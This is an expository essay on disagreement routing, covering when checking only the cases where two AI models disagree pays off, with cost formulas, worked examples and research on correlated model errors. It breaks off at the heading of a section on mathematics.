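# How the cost of settling a disagreement between AI models varies across domains

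## What it means to settle a disagreement, and what makes up the cost

Disagreement routing is a way of checking the output of artificial intelligence (AI) models. An operator gives the same case to two or more models, accepts the answer if they agree, and sends the case for checking only if their answers conflict. Noticing a conflict takes almost no effort. When answers conflict, either at least one is wrong or the question has no single answer. Someone or something then has to settle the disagreement, and the cost of doing so varies greatly between fields.

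Suppose that two models, A and B, answer questions from several fields and disagree on four of them. A offers a proof that an inequality holds for all positive numbers, while B names three numbers for which it supposedly fails. Each model writes a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the counts differ for some pairs of dates. A dates the signing of a treaty to 3 March and B to 13 March. For a patient with joint pain, a rash and fatigue, A suggests lupus and B suggests a viral infection.

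Anyone with a calculator can try B's three numbers in a minute. A computer can run both functions in a fraction of a second, but a person must first say which public holidays count. The treaty's date is in an official register, which may or may not be online. The patient may need blood tests, an hour of a rheumatologist's time and several weeks of waiting, and two rheumatologists may still disagree afterward.

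The *referee* is the program, source, measurement or person that decides a disagreement. The *settlement cost* is the money, time and delay involved in settling one disagreement, including that disagreement's share of the cost of building the referee. *Referee accuracy* is the probability that the referee's decision is right.

### Query by committee

The idea of reserving a scarce judge for contested cases is older than today's language models. It comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learning program picks the examples that a human will label. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models, the "students", on the same labelled examples. A few examples never determine a single rule, so the students learn different rules that all fit. The algorithm then finds a new input that half of the students classify as positive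 and half as negative, gets the correct label from a teacher, adds the labelled example to the training set, and repeats.

Their simplest illustration is the game of high-low. The teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, the student names a number, and the teacher replies whether it is too high or too low. The numbers that still fit all the replies form an interval. A query outside that interval yields no information, because all students who fit the earlier replies already agree on the answer. A query in the exact middle halves the interval and yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no reply can carry. Ten such queries shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its length. Random queries fall outside the interval more and more often, so the error shrinks only roughly in proportion to one over the number of queries. A committee of students comes close to halving the interval without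 anyone having to calculate the middle. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that two members can be enough for the prediction error to fall exponentially with the number of queries, provided the queries they disagree on keep yielding at least some fixed amount of information.

Where there are more than two possible labels, or an odd number of models, an even split is rare and the learner needs a number for how divided the committee is. One common measure is *vote entropy*. If C models vote and V(y) of them choose label y, it is

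H = − Σ (V(y)/C) · log₂(V(y)/C),

with the sum running over all labels that received a vote. Let three models read the patient's file. If all three answer lupus, H is 0. If two answer lupus and one a viral infection, H is about 0.92 bits. If each gives a different diagnosis, H is about 1.58 bits, and this file goes to the human first. With only two models the measure can take just two values, 0 for agreement and 1 for conflict.

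Vote entropy ranks cases by how divided the models are, but it does not measure what a ruling will cost. The early theory did not need a measure of cost, because Seung and colleagues set out to minimise the number of queries and assumed that the teacher is always right. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) named the assumptions that active learning had usually made about its source of labels: that it is infallible, that it always answers, that there is only one, and that costs play no part. None of these assumptions holds for the rheumatologist. She can be wrong, she may decline to commit herself, a colleague may disagree with her, and an hour of her time costs far more than a test run. Even within one labelling job, the time per item can vary so much that a program that ignores it saves nothing over picking items at random.

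The committee of 1992 differs from a pair of models at work in two more ways. First, the original students chose between two labels, so one side of every dispute had to be right, whereas two models that disagree about a date or a diagnosis can both be wrong. Second, the teacher's labels were used to train the students, whereas an operator who routes cases by disagreement wants the answer to the case itself. As the students improve, they disagree less often, and the learner has to search through more and more inputs to find a disputed one. This is not a problem for the operator, whose cases arrive anyway and who has fewer rulings to pay for when the models disagree less, though errors that both models share are a separate problem.

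### Settling, producing and verifying

To *settle* a disagreement is to decide which of the conflicting answers, if any, is right, with enough confidence to act on it. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence needed. A reputable encyclopedia is sufficient for a treaty date in a school essay, while a court would want the signed original.

A referee settling a disagreement starts with two candidate answers, knows that they differ, and can often see where. Producing an answer instead requires searching among everything that could be the answer, and verifying one requires establishing that it is right in every respect that matters. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, so they cannot reliably evaluate code that a model has written. If a second model points to a possible bug,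 judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it. A referee can also learn where to look from conflicting answers, without any deliberate criticism. If two functions return 21 and 22 working days for the same pair of dates, that pair is what programmers call a distinguishing input, and a person with a calendar can count the days.

A ruling between two answers establishes less than a verification would. The function that counts correctly for this pair of dates may be wrong for another pair, perhaps one on which both functions make the same error. Both answers may also be wrong. If a register rules out 3 March, the treaty may still date from 30 March, and a patient without lupus may have Lyme disease instead of a virus. Refuting one answer establishes the other only when the two cover every possibility. The inequality is such a case, since it either holds for all positive numbers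 or does not, but the referee must still distinguish refuting an argument from refuting the answer it supports. If B's three numbers satisfy the inequality, B's counterexample fails, but the inequality may still be false for other numbers. A referee therefore needs at least three possible verdicts (A, B, neither), and a fourth for questions on which competent judges with all the evidence would still disagree.

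### Whether checking is easier than answering

How much work a referee has to do depends partly on whether an answer is easier to check than to find. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this difference the asymmetry of verification, and in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* he gives examples across the whole range. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test.

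A disagreement between two models lowers the cost of checking their answers when it shows the referee where to look. Suppose that the models give different sums for the 900-digit numbers. The referee can go to the rightmost digit on which the sums differ, add the two digits in that column, and check the next column to the right for a carry. She has to look further right only if the digits in that next column add up to exactly nine, which for random digits happens one time in ten. Checking a few of the 900 columns is therefore usually enough to show that at least one sum is wrong. The saving is smaller with two essays, because the fact-checker can check only the statements on which they conflict, but will then miss any falsehood that both contain. The disagreement saves nothing for the diet, where the cost comes from waiting for results. Somebody still has to feed people bison and broccoli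 for years (Wei's example) to see what happens.

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. He traces the belief that it is to computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers have long believed that some of these problems are hard to solve (P ≠ NP). But this compares checking with solving only among problems selected for being easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that stops after finitely many steps, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

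The replies under the post object to the example on several grounds. One commenter argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. On this view, hard cases are borderline cases. Someone who ordered a pile of sand six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a better ruler, because he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. This is a good answer for things that come in many acceptable versions, such as programs and plans, but it helps much less with the treaty or the patient, where nobody can replace the question with an easier one.

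Another commenter holds that Wentworth has misread the word "verify". In the theory of NP, it means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and the author of the halting program in Wentworth's example supplied no proof. A further example in the thread, offered in support of Wentworth's point, also fits this reply. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a stranger who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also supplies the two primes, most of the difficulty disappears. This suggests that an operator settling a dispute between models should ask each model for its grounds as well as its answer.

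Wentworth replies that checking becomes hard when it has to cover every possibility, especially when an opponent may be hiding the flaw. He argues that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. His critic answers that the same threat would also stop people from writing papers. The critic adds that it is extremely hard to establish that software has no security holes, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of a particular hole, and the reporter can always prove it by breaking in. A third participant objects that confirming and repairing one fault after another never guarantees that none remain.

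Both can be right, because they concern claims of different forms. "This input breaks the function" can be proved with one example, while "nothing breaks the function" is a claim about all inputs. A single dispute can contain one claim of each kind. If A says that a program halts and B says that it runs forever, running it will prove A right if A is right. If B is right, the run never ends, and the referee needs a proof.

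It remains unclear whether people can always recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Wentworth cites the unreliability of juries, which hear two lawyers attack each other's case and still decide badly. A commenter replies that jurors may have misunderstood the criteria or chosen to ignore them, in which case their record proves little about their ability to follow an argument. Wentworth's critic had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. The evidence is weak on both sides. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later treated the ease of verification as a main difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A commenter there remarked that many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily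 verifiable answers.

### Expensive to check, or hard in some other way

In most accounts, disagreements about code, mathematics and web lookups are among the easiest to settle. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), for example, points out that a reader can test whether a web address is real by clicking on it. There is less agreement about what makes a disagreement hard to settle. According to Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025), properties are easy to verify when their ground truth is human judgement and hard to verify when it is in the world. This distinction works for the clarity of a paragraph, which any reader can judge on the spot, but less well where only a few specialists are competent to judge. A patient's illness, for instance, is a fact about the body that a doctor has to infer, so settling a dispute about it can require both a measurement and a judgement.

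Expense in the narrow sense is the easiest difficulty to deal with, because money removes it. If forty hours of a specialist's time would produce a reliable ruling, the operator can work out whether the ruling is worth paying for. Money does not remove other difficulties in the same way. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether it has been met. The working-day functions have an unclear goal until somebody decides whether a regional holiday counts. Testing cannot show which function is right before that decision, but one run is enough afterwards. Programmers call a precise statement of what a program should do a *specification*, and an outsider can mistake a missing specification for an expensive check.

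Danger can also make a disagreement hard to settle. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, is about tasks that are unsafe to verify by their outcome. A similar problem arises in medicine. A doctor could test whether a patient has lupus by withholding treatment and seeing whether the kidneys fail. The test would be inexpensive and fairly informative, but doctors aren't allowed to run it because it could seriously harm the patient.

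### The parts of the cost

The most visible cost is the referee's time multiplied by its price, which is the price of computing time for a program and a wage for a person. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, someone checking a scientific paper has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, check that the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. Ma attributes much of the cost to prose, because the author turns a web of linked claims into a line of text and every reader must then rebuild the web. A referee between two models may have to rebuild two such webs before she finds where they differ.

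Ma's remedy is the "blueprint", a file that records claims, evidence and assumptions as separate, linked items. Someone has to make it once, and every later check then takes less work. Wei makes the same observation about answer keys and test cases, which make a slow check quick for whoever has already prepared them. The cost this preparation adds to each dispute depends on how many disputes share it, and under disagreement routing that number may be small. Suppose a set of tests costs $2,000 to write and the models work through 10,000 cases. If they disagree on 5% of the cases, the tests add $4 to each dispute. If better models disagree on only 0.5%, the tests add $40.

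Disputes can take a long time to settle for two reasons. The first is that they wait in a queue, which hiring more specialists can shorten. A specialist who works eight hours a day and receives twenty one-hour disputes a day falls twelve hours further behind every day. Ma states the general condition for science, whose filters work only while the cost of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can manage. The second reason is that the answer may depend on something more specialists can't speed up, such as an antibody test developing or an election taking place.

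One ruling may also settle many disputes. Once someone has decided that regional holidays count, every later conflict over the same point is over. The ruling on the patient is good for that patient. With these parts in hand, the settlement cost of one disagreement comes to

s = (w·h + d·T)/m + K/n,

where w is the price of an hour of the referee's time and h the number of hours, d is the cost of a day's delay and T the number of days, m is the number of disputes that one ruling settles, K is the one-off cost of building the referee, and n is the number of disputes over which that cost is spread.

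The expected damage from wrong rulings should also be counted, but separately from the settlement cost s. If the referee is right with probability r and a wrong ruling does damage L, each dispute carries an expected loss of (1 − r)·L on top of s. Including this loss can change which of two referees is cheaper overall. Suppose one charges $5 and is right 80% of the time, and another charges $100 and is right 98% of the time. If a wrong ruling does $200 of damage, the expected totals are $45 for the first referee and $104 for the second. If it does $5,000 of damage, they are $1,005 and $200. The totals are equal when the damage is about $530.

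### A formula for expert checking

Economists have begun to write down the cost of human checking in a more compact form. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which machines do more and more of the work and the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify it. For a task i they put the cost of verification at

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) · t_fb(i) / S_nm.

Here t_fb(i) is the *feedback latency*, the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. S_nm is the verifier's stock of experience in work that nobody has yet managed to measure (the subscript stands for "non-measurable"). It is in the denominator because an experienced person can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. The wage w is a function of S_nm because more experienced verifiers are paid more.

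Experience can therefore lower or raise the cost. A specialist with four times the experience of a generalist and three times the wage verifies at three quarters of the generalist's cost. At five times the wage, she costs a quarter more, although she is still faster. Catalini and colleagues call the second case a "verification cost disease" and think it a real danger, since the pay of top experts often rises faster than their experience. They compare the cost c_H with a budget B, the most anyone would pay to have the task verified. When the cost exceeds the budget, a firm has an incentive to use the machine's output unchecked.

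The paper multiplies a wage by years of waiting, although the investor does not spend those years at her desk watching one company. Its justification is that she remains liable for the outcome throughout, so verification involves this long exposure as well as her hours of work. The argument is reasonable for an investor with her own money at stake. As an account of settlement cost, however, it combines hours of labour with days of delay, which can vary independently. A long legal brief may take a week to read and have no outcome to wait for, while a blood test takes five minutes of a nurse's time and three days in a laboratory.

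The formula leaves out several other parts of the cost. It has no term for building a checker, and the model counts a check that has become fully measurable, such as passing a unit test, as ordinary execution, so the checks that take the least effort are excluded by definition. It also doesn't account for a ruling that settles a hundred later cases. The omission of referee accuracy is a serious gap, because an expert who saves time by predicting the outcome is sometimes wrong, and the formula includes the time she saves but not her mistakes. Finally, c_H is the cost of verifying one output on its own. A referee who can compare it with a second answer may have far less to check, as with the few columns of the 900-digit sum, or just as much, as with the diet.

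## At what cost it pays to check only the disagreements

The simpler alternatives to disagreement routing are to accept every answer unchecked or to send every case to the referee. Which of the three policies costs least depends on the settlement cost, the damage an accepted error does, and how reliably a disagreement between the models indicates an error.

### Three policies compared

Suppose that an operator acts on the answers of model A and uses model B only to raise objections. The models disagree on a share d of all cases. A is wrong with probability q when they disagree and with probability u when they agree, so its overall error rate is

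e = d·q + (1 − d)·u.

An accepted error does damage L. A ruling costs c and is right with probability a (the formulas in the previous section wrote s and r for these two). Assume for now that the referee is equally accurate on all cases, and that whenever she is right she supplies the right answer, even if both models are wrong. Sending her a case then costs c for the ruling plus an expected (1 − a)·L for her own mistakes. The three policies have these expected costs per case:

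- check nothing: e·L
- check only disagreements: d·(c + (1 − a)·L) + (1 − d)·u·L
- check everything: c + (1 − a)·L

Routing and checking nothing differ only on the disputed cases, where a ruling replaces an expected loss of q·L. Routing is therefore cheaper than checking nothing if c is less than (q − (1 − a))·L. Routing and checking everything differ only on the agreed cases, where leaving an answer alone costs u·L. Routing is cheaper than checking everything if c is more than (u − (1 − a))·L. It is the best of the three policies when

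(u − (1 − a))·L < c < (q − (1 − a))·L.

The range of costs is (q − u)·L wide whatever the referee's accuracy. A less accurate referee shifts the range down, and any part below zero has no practical use because costs can't be negative.

As c rises, routing's advantage over checking nothing shrinks and its advantage over checking everything grows. Its advantage over the next best policy therefore peaks where the two rivals cost the same, at c = (e − (1 − a))·L, provided that this is positive. At that point routing saves d·(q − e)·L per case. Since q − e equals (1 − d)·(q − u), the peak is

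L·d·(1 − d)·(q − u).

If the referee errs more often than A does, the formula for the best cost gives a negative number, so the advantage is greatest when rulings are free and falls as they cost more. The term d·(1 − d)·(q − u) is the covariance between "the models disagree" and "A is wrong". It is zero if B always agrees, if B always disagrees, or if B's objections are unrelated to A's errors.

### A worked example

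Suppose an error costs $1,000 and the models disagree on 20% of cases. Model A is wrong half the time when they disagree and 2% of the time when they agree, so its overall error rate is 11.6%. With a perfect referee, checking only the disagreements is the best policy if settling each case costs between $20 and $500.

| Cost of one ruling | Check nothing | Check only disagreements | Check everything |
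|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $116 | $16.20 | $1 |
| $20 | $116 | $20 | $20 |
| $116 | $116 | $39.20 | $116 |
| $500 | $116 | $116 | $500 |

Routing only the disagreements to a check saves the most, about $77 per case, when settling one costs $116. When settling one costs $1, routing is the wrong policy, because $16 of its $16.20 cost comes from errors in unchecked answers on which the models agree. If a reliable check costs only cents, as a test run can, it makes sense to run it on every case, and routing adds little.

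A referee who is right 90% of the time adds $100 of expected damage to every ruling, which lowers the upper limit to $400. The lower limit drops below zero, so checking everything is no longer worthwhile even if the rulings are free. Among 1,000 agreed cases, A is wrong in 20, and this referee would correct 18 of those but make 98 right answers wrong. At 60% accuracy, the upper limit is $100 and routing saves at most $20 per case, and at 50% routing never saves money.

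These figures exclude the price of running B. If that price is m per case, the upper limit falls by m/d, the lower limit rises by m/(1 − d), and the peak falls by m. At $1 per case, the range shrinks only from $20–$500 to about $21–$495. But if an error costs $5 instead of $1,000, the peak is 38 cents before subtracting B's price, so running B at $1 per case costs more than it saves.

The argument holds only if errors are concentrated where the models disagree, the referee is more accurate than A on the cases she receives, and every ruling costs about the same.

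### Disagreement as a sign of error

For yes-or-no questions, part of the first premise follows from arithmetic. When two models disagree, exactly one is wrong, so q is one half for any two equally accurate models. When both sides of a disagreement can be wrong, q can exceed one half. The value of u is uncertain, because models that make the same error don't disagree.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well a second model's reaction predicts the errors of a first. The first model answers a question. The second processes the question and the answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and assigns a probability p_t to each of the answer's T tokens (words or pieces of words). Its *cross-model perplexity* is

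exp(−(1/T)·Σ log p_t),

which is high when the second model would hardly have given that answer. From the same pass they also computed *cross-model entropy*, which measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whatever the first model wrote there. The natural rival is the first model's own entropy, its uncertainty about its own answer.

Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 and the model's own entropy averaged 0.59. The difference was smaller on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, with 0.62 for cross-model perplexity and 0.58 for own entropy. On TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, the second model hardly helped.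 When the models had a supporting text to read, cross-model entropy scored 0.74 and own entropy 0.73. Without the text, own entropy scored higher, at 0.78 against 0.75 for cross-model perplexity.

The results may differ between the tasks because a model's own entropy is useful when the model is unsure and its wording shows it, which is common in trivia, but fails when the model is wrong and certain. For one pair on MMLU, cross-model perplexity was nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than in the other cases, while the first model's own entropy barely changed.

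Disagreement routing as defined here uses a cruder signal, which Gorbett and Jana also tested: whether the two models' answers match. This takes more compute than a single pass because the second model has to write its own answer, but it scored higher on every task. For a binary signal, the peak advantage of routing is L·e·(1 − e)·(2·AUROC − 1). The last column below applies this formula to the error rate and damage from the worked example, whose invented numbers correspond to an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC columns are averages over pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

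| Task | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Answers differ | Peak advantage per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 | $53 |
| TriviaQA with text | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | $58 |
| TriviaQA without text | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | $59 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | $82 |

Some of the high scores on GSM8K are of little practical use. One pair scored 0.985, but its first model solved 37% of the problems and its second solved 90%, so anyone who had both would use the second. Disagreement was still informative between models closer in accuracy, with a score of 0.92 for a pair that solved 84% and 90%.

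The signal can also disappear. On TriviaQA with text, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, for two models whose accuracies differed by one point, while the first model's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to knowledge gaps that the two models share. All of their models were small (270 million to 8 billion parameters). The strongest current models make fewer errors, but routing still depends on whether they share the errors that remain.

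### Errors that models share

A second answer from the same model is a poor substitute for an answer from a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from one model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data set. The errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, which is still far from independent.

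The largest survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

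This last finding holds for recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from a standard benchmark. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies helped little. Across the six frontier models tested, the errors of two models from different companies correlated at 0.42, against 0.40 for two models from Google.

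The correlation can go straight into the formula for the peak. If two models have the same error rate e on yes-or-no questions and their errors correlate at ρ, the peak is

L·e·(1 − e)·(1 − 2e)·(1 − ρ).

At the worked example's error rate of 11.6%, independent errors would give a peak of $79, so the example's figure of $77 rests on an unstated assumption that errors are nearly independent. With a correlation of 0.56, the peak falls to $35, the error rate on agreed cases rises from about 2% to about 8%, and checking everything is cheaper until a ruling costs $78.

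Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models share few errors with small open-weight ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. The covariance formula shows that such a weak model is still a worse partner for a strong judge than a second strong model. At that correlation, a judge that is 92% accurate and one that is 66% accurate, roughly the averages in the study, disagree on 35% of cases. The strong judge is wrong in only one in eight of those disputes, and the peak saving is $16 per case. Two judges at 92% with a correlation of 0.56 disagree on 6.5% of cases, and the peak saving is $27. The weak partner exposes more of the strong judge's errors (about 55%, against 40%), but it also raises many more false alarms. With a perfect referee, the strong partner is the better choice at every settlement cost at which checking only the disagreements is worthwhile.

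How often models share wrong answers varies by field, but researchers have measured this in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare. In law, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from each model's own answering habits. These figures rest on only 12 to 15 shared failures per pair, and the answer key may have been wrong for some questions.

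There is less evidence for medicine. According to *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 3,390 of 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations with language models. The share ranged from 2.9% for lifestyle advice to 74.1% for patient safety and triage. If that pattern is typical, agreement between models is least reliable where errors do the most harm. However, medical experts validated only 215 of the reproduced mistakes, so the percentages are rough.

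Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, come closest to comparing fields with one method. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. They measured a *latent* correlation, which treats each vote as a continuous score that the model converts to yes or no, and which runs higher than the plain correlation between errors. On items that a model should have rejected, eight frontier models had a latent correlation of 0.90 for factual claims and 0.78 for misconceptions. For programs and mathematics, they could measure the correlation for almost no pairs of frontier models. Reasoning before voting made no clear difference for the frontier models. For the small open-weight models, it lowered the correlation by 0.36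 in code review and by nearly 0.2 for claims and misconceptions.

#### Adding more models

Li and Hai show that when models share errors, adding more of them to a panel can lower the error rate of majority voting only to a certain floor. In their simplest model, this floor is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the latent correlation between voters and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If voters are 80% accurate and their latent correlation is 0.6, about the average between open-weight models of different families, voting can lower the error rate from 20% to 14% at best.

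Routing can do better than voting, because a single dissenter is enough to alert the referee. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84% of the time, less than the best model alone (90.5%), yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A referee who looked at every question on which any model dissented would therefore have seen nearly all of the errors, but also at least two thirds of the questions. For an operator who relies on the best model, the advantage of checking only the disagreements peaks at just $15 to $30 per case when an error costs $1,000. A larger panel reduces u but increases d.

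A better plan is to choose one partner carefully, though its maker's name is a weak guide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much compressing two models' answers together improved compression. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they treated pairs that gained little as structurally different. On ten unrelated benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Similarity of meaning did not predict this agreement. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, and nobody has yet shown that choosing partners this way improves a working system.

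The disputes don't reveal u, the error rate among agreed cases, so an operator has to check some agreed cases to estimate it. If a random sample of 200 contains four errors, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. In the worked example, this means that the settlement cost below which an operator should check every case is between $5 and $50. At $116 a ruling, the sample costs $23,200, so it makes sense only for an operator with many thousands of cases.

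### A referee who is sometimes wrong

Routing is worthwhile only if the referee's error rate is lower than q, however little the referee costs. Operators often use a larger model as the referee, but larger models are not always better, so this condition can fail even when A is wrong in half of all disputes. Ding simulated a cascade that sent science questions to a more expensive model when a cheaper one kept changing its answer. The best version got 36% of the questions right, while using the mid-sized model for every question got 40% right, because the most expensive model was more consistent but no more accurate.

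The worked example also assumed that the referee is equally accurate on all cases. If she is right with probability a_D on disputed cases and a_A on agreed ones, the range in which routing is best becomes

(u − (1 − a_A))·L < c < (q − (1 − a_D))·L.

Cases that divide two models are probably harder than average for people too. In the example, a specialist who is right on 95% of agreed cases but only 70% of disputed ones has an upper limit of $200, not the $450 suggested by her accuracy on agreed cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that models may have picked up doctors' habits of thought from the medical texts used in training, which would make doctors and models fail on the same cases. The paper also gives reasons to expect different failures, since fatigue affects only the doctor and the order of the facts in a prompt affects the model. It recommends testing both on the same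 cases, which is the only way to find a_D.

Checking the agreed cases carries the opposite danger. Errors there are rare, so a referee's false alarms can outnumber the real errors she finds. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives the same effect for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and keep those that pass a check. As the easy discoveries run out, a checker with a fixed rate of false acceptances lets in more errors than genuine discoveries, so it has to improve to keep the collection clean. A sensible operator would reduce the problem by requiring stronger evidence before overruling two models that agree. The formula for checking everything ignores this adjustment, so it makes that policy look somewhat worse than it is when the referee is fallible.

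#### What theory says about noisy labels

Query by committee comes from active learning, where researchers have worked out how much an unreliable teacher reduces the value of choosing questions well. *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) proves that if the teacher gives wrong labels at random, with a fixed probability below one half, the learner can ask each question repeatedly and take the majority answer. This preserves the exponential savings, with modestly more labels. But if no rule available to the learner is perfect, and the best has an error rate of up to β, the number of labels needed to get within ε of its error rate grows at least as β²/ε². Halving ε quadruples that number, just as it does for a learner that picks its examples at random. Choosing well can still reduce the number of labels by a constant factor, but not exponentially.

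*Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2008) covers the cases between these extremes. In the game of high-low, these are cases where the teacher becomes less reliable as the guess approaches the secret number, so that at distance x the probability that her reply is correct exceeds one half by an amount proportional to x^(κ−1). For κ above 1, the error beyond that of the best rule falls with the number of labels n as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) if the learner chooses its questions and as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) if it does not. With κ = 2, cutting this error to a tenth takes 10 times as many labels for the learner that chooses and about 32 times as many for the other. As κ grows, both figures approach 100 and the benefit of choosing disappears.

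These theorems are about training a model, so their rates don't carry over to an operator who wants rulings on particular cases, though the mechanism does. A good selection rule sends the referee the borderline cases, where she is least reliable. If she is right 90% of the time, a majority of three independent opinions is right 97% of the time, at three times the cost. If she is right 55% of the time, it takes about 270 opinions for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Buying more opinions is impractical for a dispute of that kind, and the operator needs either a different sort of evidence or a policy for handling cases that stay uncertain.

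### Cases that cost different amounts

The formulas used one settlement cost for every case. Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, timed people as they labelled text and images in four real projects. The time depended on both the labeller and the item. A program that doesn't account for these differences can lose all its advantage over random choice, because the items it picks as most informative are often slow to label. Settles and colleagues could sometimes predict how long an item would take.

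A router faces the same risk. A disagreement can make a case easier to check, by showing the referee where to look, or it can be a sign that the case is long and complicated and would take anyone hours to check. If disputed cases cost more than agreed ones, the operator should compare the cost of a ruling on a disputed case with its limit, (q − (1 − a_D))·L, and the cost of a ruling on an agreed case with its own limit, (u − (1 − a_A))·L. These two decisions are independent, so it can be worth checking the agreed cases but not the disputed ones. This combination is unusual, but it can occur when agreed cases take seconds to check and disputed ones take days.

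An operator who has estimates for individual cases does not need fixed policies. A ruling is worth buying if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its price. If the budget cannot cover all such rulings, the operator should first buy those that prevent the most expected damage per dollar. Suppose a ruling on a date costs $10 and prevents $100 of expected damage, while a ruling on a diagnosis costs $200 and prevents $450. Both are worth buying, but $2,000 spent on dates prevents $20,000 of expected damage, while the same sum spent on diagnoses prevents $4,500.

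Donmez and Carbonell extended this reasoning to the choice of referee. Their program selects an example and a labeller together, weighing the expected value of the label against its price. In their simulations, one labeller was expensive and always right, while a cheaper one sometimes refused to answer or guessed on examples it found hard. In another version, the price rose with the difficulty of the example. Because the program starts with no data on where the cheap labeller is weak, it first spends part of the budget on a few typical examples from each region of the data and estimates that labeller's reliability from the replies. Choosing the example and labeller together usually gave a more accurate model for the same money than relying on a single labeller.

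An operator who routes disagreements can likewise compute c + (1 − a)·L for each available referee on each kind of dispute and use the referee with the lowest result. When an error costs $1,000, the previous section's $5 referee, which is 80% accurate, comes to $205 per ruling, and its $100 referee, which is 98% accurate, comes to $120. In the worked example, sending only the disagreements to the $100 referee costs $40 per case. Sending it every case costs $120, slightly more than the $116 cost of checking nothing.

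## Mathematics: settling by a machine-checked proof

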